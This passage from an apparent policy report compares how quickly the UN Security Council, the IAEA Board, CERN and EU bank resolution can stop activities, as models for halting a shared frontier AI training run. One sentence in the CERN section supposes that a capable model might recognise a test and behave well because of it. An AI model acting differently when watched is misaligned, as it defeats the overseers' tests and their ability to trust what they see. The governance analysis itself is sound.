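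Russia did not withdraw, and the resolution did not legally oblige it to. Uniting for Peace lets the Assembly meet faster but does not add to its powers, which under the Charter are mostly to recommend. The International Court of Justice held in 1962 that the Assembly must refer matters needing coercive action to the Council. The Council adopted no resolution on the substance of the war until 24 February 2025, three years after the invasion, when Resolution 2774 urged a swift end to the conflict but did not order Russia to stop. A year later the Assembly was still calling for a ceasefire.

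A recommendation can work when powerful states back it. Uniting for Peace was first used to call an emergency session in 1956. Israel, Britain and France had attacked Egypt, and Britain and France had vetoed Council action. The Assembly called for a ceasefire within four days of the first attack and created the first UN peacekeeping force soon afterwards. Britain and France stopped fighting within about a week of the first bombing, largely because the US put financial pressure on Britain. No country had comparable leverage over Russia in 2022.

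The Assembly added a milder check in April 2022. It must now debate every veto within ten working days, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the matter. Gaston lists 20 occasions when permanent members used the veto between May 2022 and April 2026. The median wait for an Assembly meeting works out at 12 days. The shortest was one day, in October 2023, when the Assembly could resume an emergency session on Palestine that had been open since 1997.

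### The 2026 Iran war

The US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases. Security Council Report's *Emergency Meeting on the Military Escalation in the Middle East* (2026) reports that France and several other members asked that morning for a meeting. They disagreed over the agenda item, and Britain, as president, had to choose one. Even so, the Council was due to meet at 4 p.m. the same day.

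The Security Council took eleven days to adopt Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours and demanded that they stop. It passed 13–0 because China and Russia abstained, and The Online Citizen's *UN Security Council condemns Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan* (2026) reports that 135 other UN members co-sponsored it. A competing Russian draft calling for a general ceasefire got four votes in favour, two against and nine abstentions, so it would have failed even without a veto.

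The Council then tried to agree on a measure authorising force. Iran was disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. On 21 March Bahrain circulated a draft that would have authorised states to use "all necessary means" to keep the strait open. Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) describes what happened to the draft over the next 17 days.

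Bahrain tested each version with a silence procedure, under which a text moves forward unless a member objects before a deadline. China and Russia objected twice, and France, supported by Greece, also objected. Bahrain removed the reference to Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on enforcement, limited the authorised use of force to defence, and eventually dropped the authorisation altogether. The sixth revision only encouraged states to coordinate defensive efforts such as escorting ships. China and Russia still vetoed it on 7 April, although eleven members voted in favour.

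The bargaining took more than two weeks and left a text too weak to compel anyone. The General Assembly debated the veto nine days later but adopted no resolution, which Gaston suggests may have been another missed opportunity. In May the US and Bahrain circulated another draft, but Dawn's *US, Bahrain float UNSC resolution on Hormuz* (2026) reported that it was unclear when members would vote on it.

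Fighting between the US and Iran flared up again on 26 June. The United Nations' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge, as Security Council Meets* (2026) records the emergency meeting that followed at Bahrain's request. By the time members spoke, the two countries had agreed on 28 June to stop attacking each other, and Qatar was hosting talks. Bahrain's foreign minister complained that Iran was violating Resolution 2817 and said the value of resolutions lies in carrying them out.

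### What determines the Council's speed

The table gives approximate times from the event to the Council's first substantive resolution on it and to the first measure with some force.

| Event | First resolution | First measure with force behind it |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea invades the South, 1950 | About a day | About three days (recommended military help) |
| Iraq invades Kuwait, 1990 | 11 hours | 4 days (embargo); 119 days (force to free Kuwait) |
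| Genocide in Rwanda, 1994 | 15 days (cut the UN force) | 41 days (arms embargo, larger force) |
| Attacks on the US, 2001 | About a day | 17 days (asset freezes) |
| Russia invades Ukraine, 2022 | 3 years (urged an end to the war); first draft vetoed within two days | None |
| US and Israel attack Iran, 2026 | 11 days | None by the end of June; vetoed after 38 days |

The Council can meet within hours and adopt a text on the same day, and sanctions can follow within a week. Its speed depends much more on what the permanent members want than on its procedures. In 1990 and 2001 none of them opposed action, and in 1950 the Soviet Union, which would have, was absent. In 2022 the attacker, Russia, was a permanent member. Over Rwanda, the permanent members had too little at stake to hurry.

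These famous cases might be unrepresentative. Researchers have studied larger samples, though mostly to explain how conflicts reach the Council's agenda, which comes before any decision. Binder and Golub (2020), in *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council*, note that some civil conflicts reach the agenda within days, others after years or decades, and some never. *Selective attention*, which covers 1989 to 2019, finds that the Council is more likely to take up deadlier conflicts and, more surprisingly, conflicts over which its members have divergent interests.

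That finding need not contradict the cases above, because a dispute can easily reach the agenda without the Council acting on it. The Council discussed the Iran war on the day it began. Gaston's list of vetoes shows where disputes get stuck. Russia used its veto on 12 of the 20 occasions and the US on eight. China joined Russia on four, and Britain and France never used theirs. All eight American vetoes concerned Israel and the Palestinians, including one on Palestinian membership of the UN. The list omits drafts that members abandoned because they expected a veto, so it understates the veto's effect.

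An AI emergency would probably affect the interests of several permanent members. The US and Britain would both be founders of Forethought's project, and either could veto a Council order to halt it. China would be outside the project and has leading AI developers of its own. It might want the training run stopped whether or not it was dangerous, so the US would have reason to distrust any evidence China presented.

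The Council would act fastest after an accident that frightened all five permanent members equally, as the attacks of 2001 did. Even then, judging by past cases, it would need about a day to issue a statement and several days to pass a binding order, which is far too slow for agents that do their damage within hours. If the emergency were a seizure by the US government, the Council could do nothing because the US would have a veto, as Russia did. The Council might also fail to act in time on a gradual acceleration of AI research, as it did in Rwanda, because no single event would force members to respond.

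### Who can end a measure

The veto can also keep a measure in place after it has begun. The embargo on Iraq had no expiry date, so ending it required a new resolution, which any permanent member could block. The US and Britain resisted lifting it long after Iraq had left Kuwait, and the main trade sanctions lasted nearly thirteen years, until May 2003.

When a measure has an expiry date, a veto can end it by blocking its renewal. A "snapback" rule revived UN sanctions on Iran in 2025, and the mandate of the expert panel monitoring them ran out on 26 September 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that eleven members voted on 17 September to extend the mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the extension. Duration was also an issue in the Hormuz talks. Bahrain's first draft would have lasted until the Council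 decided otherwise. Some members objected, and a later version set a period of at least six months.

If the Council ordered a halt with no end date, any one of the five permanent members could keep the run stopped indefinitely by vetoing a resolution to lift it. If the halt expired unless renewed, one of them could veto the renewal and let training restart. A vote to confirm a halt after it has begun would have the same weakness under the Council's rules, because one permanent member could end a halt that the other fourteen members wanted to keep.

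## The IAEA Board of Governors: quick meetings, slow findings

The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna includes rival powers, decides by majority, and gives no member a veto. The Agency's inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, a job they call safeguards. When something looks wrong, the inspectors report it, and the 35 governments on the Board decide what it means. The outgoing Board usually designates 13 of its members, mainly countries with advanced nuclear industries, and the Agency's full membership elects the other 22.

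### How the Board meets and votes

Any Board member, the chairman, or the Director General, who heads the Agency's staff, can call a meeting. Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, members normally get at least 72 hours' notice, but the chairman can waive this in exceptional circumstances. The Director General must also tell the Board urgently about any fact that may require it to act.

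Each member has one vote, and two thirds of the governors must be present. A few decisions, such as setting the budget, need a two-thirds majority. Most others need only more votes in favour than against, and abstentions don't count. If nine governments sharing an AI project used this simple majority, undecided governments couldn't block a halt by abstaining. Under a rule requiring six of the nine votes, four abstentions would block it. With a simple majority, a vote of three to one with five abstentions would stop the training run, but three governments could also cause a false halt.

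Another of the Board's rules would work badly in an emergency. The Board can't reconsider a rejected proposal for four months unless two thirds of those voting agree. In a project with that rule, a dangerous training run could continue after one failed vote to halt it, even as the evidence against it grew.

### North Korea: nine months to a finding

In May 1992 North Korea gave the Agency its first account of its nuclear material, saying it had separated a small amount of plutonium, which can be used in bombs, in a single operation in 1990. By July, inspectors had samples that did not fit this account. In a briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), Director General Hans Blix compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to "two gloves which don't match". There had to be more plutonium, but the analysis could not show whether it was grams or kilograms.

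Much of the delay came about because the Agency gave North Korea the benefit of the doubt. First declarations often contain mistakes, which the Agency usually clears up by asking questions. In September 1992 two officials visited a suspicious building and saw only one storey, but satellite pictures later showed a lower floor hidden by landscaping. The Agency first asked for another informal visit, which it thought North Korea would accept more readily than a formal inspection.

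The formal stage was faster. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) allows a precise count.

| Date (1993) | What happened | Days since the demand |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Blix demands a special inspection of two sites | 0 |
| 25 February | The Board backs the demand and asks for a report within a month | 16 |
| 12 March | North Korea announces that it will leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges it to accept inspections | 31 |
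| 18 March | The Board meets and confirms that the obligation still applies | 37 |
| 1 April | The Board finds non-compliance and decides to report it to the Security Council | 51 |

North Korea had refused access to the two sites, and the Board treated the refusal as non-compliance, so it didn't have to prove that North Korea was hiding plutonium. A refusal is much easier to establish than a secret stockpile. The Board had also set short deadlines for an answer.

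The Security Council took another 40 days to respond. On 11 May it called on North Korea to honour its obligations but imposed no sanctions.

### Iran: three and a half years to the Security Council

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret plant at Natanz to enrich uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. On 10 November 2003 the Director General gave the Board a detailed report on Iran's breaches, which included undeclared nuclear material and facilities. The Board did not find Iran non-compliant until 24 September 2005. The resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2005), based the finding on the breaches detailed in the 2003 report.

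The Board therefore had enough evidence for 22 months before it acted. Inspectors still had open questions about the rest of Iran's programme, but the Board waited mainly for diplomatic reasons. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which had agreed to suspend enrichment, and a finding might have ended the talks. The Board acted after Iran resumed part of its nuclear work in August 2005.

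Even then the Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. The *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006) explains that members deferred the report in September and again in November to give Iran another chance to choose diplomacy. Britain, France and Germany then asked for a special meeting. They submitted a draft on 1 February 2006, according to the IAEA (2006), and three days later the Board adopted a resolution reporting Iran to the Council.

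The delay did bring broader support. The September resolution passed with 22 votes in favour, one against and 12 abstentions. The IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2006) records the February vote as 27 to three, with five abstentions. Russia and China, which had abstained in September, voted in favour in February. The Board could have outvoted both of them in 2003, but either could have vetoed any action by the Security Council.

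In July 2006, nearly four years after the disclosure, the Council issued a binding demand that Iran suspend enrichment. Iran did not comply, and the UK government noted that it still had not done so by mid-2008, despite three further resolutions.

### Ukraine: seven days to a resolution

Russian troops seized the closed Chernobyl nuclear plant on 24 February 2022, the first day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Board held a special meeting on 2 March. The next day it voted 26 to two, with five abstentions, to call on Russia to stop all actions against Ukraine's nuclear facilities. Russia and China cast the two votes against.

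The Board could act within a week because it needed no inspection to establish that Russian soldiers were inside a nuclear plant. The resolution had no visible effect on Russian forces, which attacked Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear power plant, within hours and captured it on 4 March. The Board was still discussing the danger to Ukraine's reactors nearly four years later. Davenport (2026), in *IAEA Board Discusses Nuclear Safety in Ukraine*, reports that it held an extraordinary meeting on 30 January 2026, at the request of the Netherlands, after repeated Russian strikes on Ukraine's energy infrastructure.

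### Iran again, 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran non-compliant for a second time. According to the Saudi Gazette, three members voted against, eleven abstained and two did not vote, which leaves 19 in favour. The dispute, over traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared, had lasted more than six years.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities early the next morning. It had prepared the operation for months and did not need anyone's vote. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that the Director General, Rafael Grossi, informed both the Board and the Security Council the same day. The Board held an emergency session on 16 June and met again on 23 June, the day after the US joined the bombing. The IAEA's chronology lists a briefing on each of those dates but no resolution. Iran then suspended cooperation and kept inspectors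 away from the bombed sites.

The IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council but sets no deadline. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) gives an account by the sponsors of the eventual report, who said the Board had put it off at meetings in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026. On 9 September 2026, 15 months after the finding of non-compliance, the Board voted to report Iran by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. By then, the Agency had lost track of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

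The IAEA board's report of Iran to the UN Security Council was the first such report in 20 years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China opposed the report and can veto any response. UN sanctions on Iran had already returned in 2025 by another route.

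While the report was on hold, the US and Israel attacked Iran again, on Saturday 28 February 2026. Arab News' *UN nuclear agency holds special meeting on Iran* (2026) reported that Iran and then Russia asked for a special session that day. The Board met at 8 a.m. GMT on Monday, with less than the usual 72 hours' notice. Dawn's *UN nuclear agency’s board to meet on Monday* (2026) reported that the Board's regular quarterly meeting was due to start an hour later, so the governors would have been there anyway.

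Grossi had little to tell the Board. In his statement (IAEA, 2026), he reported no sign that any nuclear installation had been hit and no rise in radiation in neighbouring countries. But Iran's nuclear regulator was not answering the Agency's emergency centre, so he couldn't check with the people on site.

### Where the time went

| Episode | Warning to first Board resolution or statement | Warning to non-compliance finding | Finding to report to the Security Council |
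|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992–93 | 7 months | 9 months | Same day |
| Iran, 2002–06 | 10 months | 37 months | 4 months |
| Ukraine, 2022 | 7 days | No finding | No report |
| Iran, 2019–26 | About a year | About 6 years | 15 months |

The Board used the same voting rules in every case, so the rules cannot explain why one case took a week and another took six years. The Board acted quickly when the facts were obvious, more slowly when a government controlled the evidence, and most slowly when its own members preferred to keep negotiating.

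The lack of an agreed procedure may also have caused delays. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, no document sets out how the Agency should prepare a report on non-compliance, and its staff had to invent the process. Custodians of a shared AI project could avoid this by agreeing beforehand which test results or logs would justify a halt.

### What the Board can order

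The Board cannot shut down a reactor or an enrichment plant. It can call on a country to correct a breach, and it must report non-compliance to the Agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the country doesn't comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of equipment and material. It can also recommend that the Agency's full membership suspend the country's rights as a member, which takes a two-thirds vote.

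These penalties work only on a country that values what the Agency provides. In June 1994 the Board suspended most of its assistance to North Korea, and three days later North Korea left the Agency.

Legal authority over a plant can also fail if someone else controls the site. In June 2023 Ukraine's nuclear regulator ordered all six reactors at Zaporizhzhia into cold shutdown, the safest state for a reactor that isn't in use. The plant's Russian management kept at least one reactor hot, to produce steam, until April 2024. IAEA inspectors at the plant could only observe and advise.

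Governments may accept majority voting on the Board partly because the Board is weak. Russia lost the vote in March 2022 but still captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant the next day and kept it. A government that could lose a frontier training run through such a vote would have a much stronger reason to demand a veto. The Board shows that rival powers can share a body without vetoes, but not that they would accept majority voting in a body that could stop their most valuable projects.

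### The Convention on Early Notification

The IAEA's members have agreed on faster warnings, which are easier to accept than orders. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce it publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout.

On 13 June the Board asked for a special session of the General Conference, the meeting of all the Agency's members. The session opened on 24 September, 103 days later. The agenda paper from the IAEA (1986) shows that the conference had to suspend its rule that such sessions open within 90 days. The conference adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, and the treaty came into force a month later, six months after the accident, which is quick for diplomacy.

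The convention applies to accidents that release radioactive material, or are likely to, and could significantly affect another country. The government responsible must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and supply details such as the time and place. Each member names a contact point for sending and receiving warnings. But the convention sets no deadline in hours, and it doesn't require anyone to shut down a reactor or vote on doing so.

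A similar treaty for AI would shorten only the notification step. In the invented 72-hour example from the first section, notification took two hours, so an instant warning would still leave 70 hours. The treaty would save much more time if a project's host was hiding a problem, but that host would also be the least likely to send a warning. Sweden learned of Chernobyl from its own instruments. Custodians would be safer with monitors that send their readings to every founder at once.

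### An "IAEA for AI"

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI projects. A close copy of the IAEA could inspect data centres and bring governments together within about two days, but it could not stop a training run.

Establishing that a run should stop would also be slow. The Board made its finding on North Korea 51 days after Blix's demand and nine months after the first inconsistencies. At the pace in Forethought's example of very rapid progress, algorithmic efficiency would improve about fivefold in 51 days and more than 5,000-fold in nine months.

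Custodians of a shared project would have better access than the IAEA had in North Korea or Iran, because they could keep their own staff and instruments in the data centres from the first day. After an accident that worried everyone equally, they might agree on the facts within hours. But a host government that was seizing the project would shut the others out, as North Korea did to the IAEA.

The 1993 case suggests that the founders could treat a loss of access as grounds for a halt in itself, so that nobody would have to prove what the host was doing. For example, if a host cut off the agreed readings from its data centre and did not restore them within six hours, the other custodians would stop the chips they controlled. A damaged cable might sometimes cause a false halt, which would be tolerable if the run could restart quickly. The larger risk is that a host could veto the run by cutting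 the connection on purpose, so the other founders would need a way to resume training without that host.

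## The CERN Council and the people who run the accelerators

The IAEA inspects nuclear plants that belong to individual countries. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is closer to a shared AI project because its member governments own and pay for its machines together. The largest is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), in which two beams of protons travel in opposite directions around a 26.7 km underground ring and collide. Governments, managers and automatic systems can all stop work at CERN, in times ranging from years to less than a thousandth of a second.

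### What the Council decides

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member state one vote on the Council and allows it to send up to two delegates. Most decisions need a simple majority of the states voting, as on the IAEA Board. Larger matters, such as new research programmes and cooperation agreements with other countries, need two thirds of all member states, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Admitting a new member requires unanimity, but no government has a standing veto over CERN's operations.

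The Council appoints a Director-General to run the laboratory and can dismiss them by a two-thirds vote. No article of the Convention covers stopping an accelerator, so in practice stopping one is part of the Director-General's job. The Convention also forbids staff to seek or accept instructions from any government. If an AI project adopted the same rule, its engineers could not lawfully obey a minister at home who asked them to keep a training run going.

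The Council can meet at short notice. Under its current rules of procedure, its president or any five member states can call an extraordinary session (CERN, 2023). Members normally get ten days' notice, but the president can waive this in extreme urgency. However, members must receive any document that needs a decision at least seven days before the session, and the Council can make an exception only if no member objects. One government could therefore delay an urgent decision for about a week, even though it can't veto the decision itself.

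### Russia: 12 days to the first measures, 33 months to the last

The CERN Council faced little political difficulty when it began responding to Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Russia was an observer with no vote on the Council, and all 23 member states had just condemned the invasion at the UN.

| Date | What happened | Days since the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2022 | A special session suspends Russia's observer status and rules out new collaborations | 12 |
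| 25 March 2022 | The Council suspends joint events, work on each other's scientific committees and new contracts for people from Russian institutes | 29 |
| 16 June 2022 | The Council declares that it intends to end the cooperation agreement when it expires | 112 |
| December 2023 | The Council takes the final decision to end it | About 660 |
| 30 November 2024 | The agreement expires and relations with Russian institutes end | 1,010 |

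The measures of 8 March left existing collaborations alone (CERN, 2022). CERN's managers went further without waiting for the Council, and by 25 March they had suspended all exchanges of money, materials and staff with Russia. The Council later praised them for it.

Russian institutes nevertheless remained members of the LHC experiments. According to CERN's *Minutes of the 55th Plenary Session of the LHC Resources Review Boards* (2022), institutes in Russia and Belarus and the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental laboratory near Moscow, were due to contribute about 20 million Swiss francs to upgrades of the two largest experiments. This was one reason a quick break was awkward, and CERN had to plan how to manage without them.

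Of the 1,010 days, 898 came after the Council declared its intention in June 2022, so waiting for the agreement to expire accounts for up to 89% of the delay. The agreement ran for five years and renewed automatically unless one side gave notice at least six months before the end. But the Council also chose to wait. According to CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), members had planned in March to decide in June whether to suspend the agreements, so they evidently thought they could act before the expiry date. In June they let the agreement run and promised to keep watching events in Ukraine, which left them free to change their minds if the war ended.

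Automatic renewal eventually forced a decision. The agreement with Belarus expired on 27 June 2024, so CERN had to give notice by late December 2023. The Council took its final decision on both countries that month, as CERN (2023) announced. If members had failed to agree, cooperation would have continued for another five years. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that one nuclear physics laboratory was exempt even after November 2024.

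The Council was cutting political ties and had no dangerous machine to stop, so the 33 months are weak evidence of how long it would take in an emergency. The 12 days it took to respond to the invasion are more informative. The members agreed with each other, the facts were plain and Russia could not vote, yet the IAEA Board responded in seven days, with Russia and China voting against. The founders of an AI project would also be wise to write the terms for suspending a member into the treaty, because otherwise a member that broke the rules might keep its place until the agreement expired.

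### How managers stop the machines

In autumn 2022, Europe was short of energy and CERN was one of France's largest electricity consumers. Swissinfo reported in early September that CERN officials were drafting plans to pause experiments when demand peaked, and would show the plans to member governments at the end of the month. The officials hoped to switch off other accelerators first and keep the LHC running.

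CERN's electricity supplier, the French company EDF, then asked for the whole complex to begin its winter shutdown two weeks early. A revised *LHC Schedule 2022* is dated 26 September, three days before the Council's session opened, which suggests that managers had already made the decision. CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Ninth Session of the Council* (2022) records a presentation to the Council on the change and a unanimous vote on the budget, but no vote on the early stop. CERN announced the plan on 30 September, and at 6 a.m. on 28 November the engineer in charge of the LHC dumped the last beams of the year.

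The stop came about 12 weeks after the first reports, but most of that time was notice to the scientists. Physics World's *CERN slashes experiment time next year by 20% as energy costs bite* (2022) reports that the stop forced CERN to postpone the year's collisions of lead nuclei. Several research teams asked to continue past 28 November. Committees of accelerator staff handled these requests, so governments didn't have to arbitrate between the teams. The committees refused most of them but later accepted one from ISOLDE, a facility that produces beams of unstable nuclei.

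Managers had also prepared for faster cuts. Under an agreement of 2 November, EDF could ask CERN, with two days' notice, to reduce its power use for three to six hours, and CERN would try to accept up to three such requests a week. The control centre would carry them out without involving anyone outside the accelerators. This was a modest form of pre-delegated authority, in which an outside party could initiate a cut on terms agreed beforehand.

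CERN closed down much faster at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It had its first confirmed case on 7 March 2020. On 15 March the Director-General told staff that only work essential for the site's safety and security could continue from that Friday, 20 March, when "safe mode" began, according to slides from CERN (2020). About 6,500 people normally came to the site each day. The ATLAS Collaboration (2020), which runs one of the LHC's experiments, explained that cooling, electrical and safety systems stayed on so that work could resume fairly quickly.

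Five days probably slightly overstates how fast CERN can stop its machines. The LHC was already in a long maintenance shutdown and no accelerator was running, so staff only had to stop repair and upgrade work. Restarting took longer. People began to return on 18 May, and by October *New schedule for CERN’s accelerators and experiments*, in Accelerating News, was reporting that the first test beams would be four months late.

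People below the Council also plan much longer stops. According to Lamont, the director for accelerators, machine and experiment teams worked with CERN's directors to set the schedule for the LHC's current upgrade shutdown, which was due to start in July 2026 and last until 2030. CERN Courier says the Council was "presented with" the schedule. Governments seem content to leave such choices to managers when they have already approved the programme and its budget and a delay affects them all alike.

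### The beam dump

No manager could react in time to a fault in the beam itself. At the LHC's design energy, each beam stores as much energy as 80 kg of explosives. According to Schmidt's *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines*, the fastest ordinary failure is a loss of power to certain magnets near the experiments. The beam would shift noticeably within 0.7 milliseconds and hit the blocks that shield the rest of the machine within 10 milliseconds. The designers therefore required the protection system to detect the fault and remove the beam in less than a millisecond.

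About 3,700 monitors around the ring detect particles that stray from the beam. According to *Fast Failures in the LHC and the future High Luminosity LHC* (2020), they can trigger a beam dump in 80 microseconds, slightly less than the 89 microseconds a proton takes to go round once. The request travels along signal loops to the dumping system, which waits for a short gap in the stream of protons so that its magnets can switch on without spraying particles across the machine. The magnets then steer the beam out of the ring and spread it over a ten-metre block of carbon. *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (Wenninger, 2016) puts the delay after the request at up to about three turns, or 270 microseconds.

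Any one of 189 inputs can trigger the dumping system, including those from the magnets, the experiments, the tunnel doors and the operators' buttons. The same signal also blocks new beam from entering, so a faulty input can keep the machine stopped until somebody deals with it.

Staff can tell the system to ignore some inputs during tests while the beam is too weak to damage the equipment, but nobody may override those inputs once the beam is stronger. Specialists loosened the definition of a safe beam when it proved too strict for commissioning, so the limit depends partly on human judgement. A panel with one representative from each main protection system decides questions such as when a monitor should trigger a beam dump. Wenninger reports that CERN's management has accepted the panel's recommendations in almost all cases.

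CERN's *Accelerator Complex Status* (2022) records faults from a typical week. On 24 October 2022, a fault on a French power line lowered the voltage by 9% for 90 milliseconds, and the LHC dumped its beams. Four days later, a false reading from a flow sensor stopped a detector at another accelerator, and an on-call technician had to override the value.

Such a system can miss some faults, as the LHC's worst accident shows. On 19 September 2008, before the first collisions and with no beam to dump, a badly soldered joint between two magnets failed and set off an electric arc. The accident damaged about 700 metres of the accelerator, and repairs and recommissioning took until November 2009. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, notes that far more helium escaped than an earlier risk analysis had assumed for the worst credible case. Sakharov also warns against reducing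 safety to separate limits on a few quantities, because faults can combine.

### Would governments accept the same for AI training?

CERN's member states let an automatic system overrule everyone in the control room, probably because they lose almost nothing by it. French and German instruments would measure a stray proton alike. A false halt also does little harm. Schmidt gives about 10 minutes for refilling the ring and 20 for bringing the beams back to full energy, but operators must first ramp the magnets down and set the machine up again, so a dump usually interrupts research for several hours. A serious accident could stop it for years. If a false dump lost five hours of research and an accident lost one year, the rule from the first section would make a dump worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger was above about 1 in 1,750. And no member gets ahead of another while the beam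 is off, since CERN does no military work and has to publish its results.

AI training would most easily meet the condition that false halts do little harm, provided the halts were short, because a stopped run can resume from its last saved copy. LHC operators can look for a faulty part and check it before they restart, but staff might need weeks to decide what an alarming test result from an AI model meant. The run would either stay stopped all that time or restart before they had decided.

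Physical criteria are harder to find for AI. To learn how much beam the LHC's equipment could survive, CERN fired protons from a smaller accelerator into a stack of metal plates and found the intensity at which copper was damaged. Nobody can safely test the loss of control of an advanced AI system in the same way. A capable model, unlike a proton beam, might also recognise a test and behave well because of it. Some triggers, such as a lost connection to a data centre or a large transfer of data out of it, would be as objective as those at CERN. But they would be better at detecting theft or seizure than at showing that the model itself had become dangerous.

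The last condition would probably fail, because any halt gives rival developers outside the project time to catch up. A founder with enough chips to train alone, as the US could in Forethought's design, might even welcome a halt that held back the other members. The condition may not be essential, since stock exchanges run automatic halts although some traders gain from them. But it affects how many sensors should have to agree before a halt. The LHC can stop on a single signal because nobody has a reason to fake one. If an AI project required two custodians' sensors to agree, one custodian could not stop the run with a false alarm, but it could block a justified halt by disabling its own sensor.

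## European bank resolution: closing a bank overnight

CERN's beam dump is fast because no human takes part in it. The European Union's procedure for failing banks is slower but closer to a multinational halt. Officials from several institutions decide overnight what to do with the bank.

A bank lends out most of the money its customers deposit, so it can run out of cash within hours if many of them withdraw at once. It then can't open the next morning, and customers of other banks may panic too. The authorities therefore try to act while markets are closed. This is harder when a bank operates in several countries, because each government wants to protect its own depositors and taxpayers. In September 2008 Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to rescue Fortis, which had large businesses in all three. Within a week the Dutch government had bought the Dutch parts.

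In response to that financial crisis, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) No 806/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). It gave a new EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, responsibility for the largest banks in the euro area and in other EU countries that join the scheme. "Resolution" means selling, splitting or restructuring a failing bank by order, without shareholders' consent and outside ordinary insolvency.

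### The steps of Article 18

Article 18 of the regulation sets out the procedure. The 2014 version, described here, governed all the cases below.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises these banks, consults the Board and decides whether a bank is "failing or likely to fail". A bank meets this test if it has broken the conditions of its licence badly enough to lose it, owes more than it owns, can't pay its debts or needs exceptional state support. The first three also count if they will happen in the near future. The ECB can't block the procedure by doing nothing, because the Board can announce that it intends to make the finding itself and may do so if the ECB hasn't made one within three days.

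The Board then checks two more conditions. First, a private buyer or the supervisor must have no realistic prospect of preventing the failure in time. Second, resolution must be in the public interest, meaning that ordinary insolvency would protect depositors, public money and financial stability less well. If both conditions hold, the Board adopts a resolution scheme and immediately sends it to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

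The Commission has 24 hours to endorse the scheme or object to the parts that involve discretion. It can only ask the Council, where the EU's national governments vote, to decide two questions: whether resolution is in the public interest, and whether to change substantially the amount the scheme takes from a fund that banks pay into. The Commission must ask within the first 12 hours so that governments have time to vote before the 24 hours are up. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2016/228* (2015), they vote in writing because the deadline is tight.

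If the Commission objects, or the Council changes the amount drawn from the fund, the Board has eight hours to rewrite the scheme, so the new version is due at most 32 hours after the Board sent the original. If the Council finds that resolution is not in the public interest, the bank goes into an orderly winding-up under national law. If nobody objects and the Commission endorses the scheme, it takes effect and the national authorities carry it out.

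A government that dislikes a scheme can't stop it alone. It must persuade the Commission to make a proposal within 12 hours and then win a simple majority in the Council, now 14 of 27 governments. The Council's silence counts as consent, as in NATO's silence procedure, except that in NATO a single objection is enough to block a decision.

### Banco Popular, 6–7 June 2017

The Board first used these powers on Banco Popular, Spain's sixth-largest banking group. The times below come from *The resolution of Banco Popular* (Mesnard, Margerit and Magnus, 2017), a briefing for the European Parliament, and from a judgment of the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts.

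| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 June, 15:30 | Banco Popular runs out of cash and tells the Spanish supervisor |
| By 21:30 | The ECB concludes that the bank is failing or likely to fail |
| Midnight | The deadline for bids passes |
| 7 June, 03:12 | Santander, the only bidder left, offers €1 |
| 05:13 | The Board sends its scheme to the Commission |
| 06:00 | Santander learns that its offer has succeeded |
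| 06:30 | The Commission endorses the scheme |
| 07:00 | Santander signs |

The Commission gave its endorsement 15 hours after the cash ran out and about nine hours after the ECB's finding. The bank opened that morning as part of Santander, with no losses for depositors. Shareholders and the holders of about €2 billion of bonds designed to absorb losses lost their entire investment.

The Commission used only 77 minutes of the 24 hours it had. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1246* (2017) consists of five short recitals and two articles, and its reasoning is simply that the Commission agrees with the Board. The Commission could act this quickly because its officials didn't have to start from nothing at 05:13. It has a permanent observer at the Board's meetings, with access to all the documents. Santander was also told the result half an hour before the endorsement,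 so the authorities evidently expected no objection.

The preparation took at least two weeks. On 23 May the Board hired the accounting firm Deloitte to value the bank, and on Saturday 3 June it told FROB, Spain's resolution authority, to look for a buyer. Mesnard and colleagues infer that the Board was already discussing a draft scheme that day. Banco Popular had been trying to sell itself since April, so potential buyers had already been able to study its accounts.

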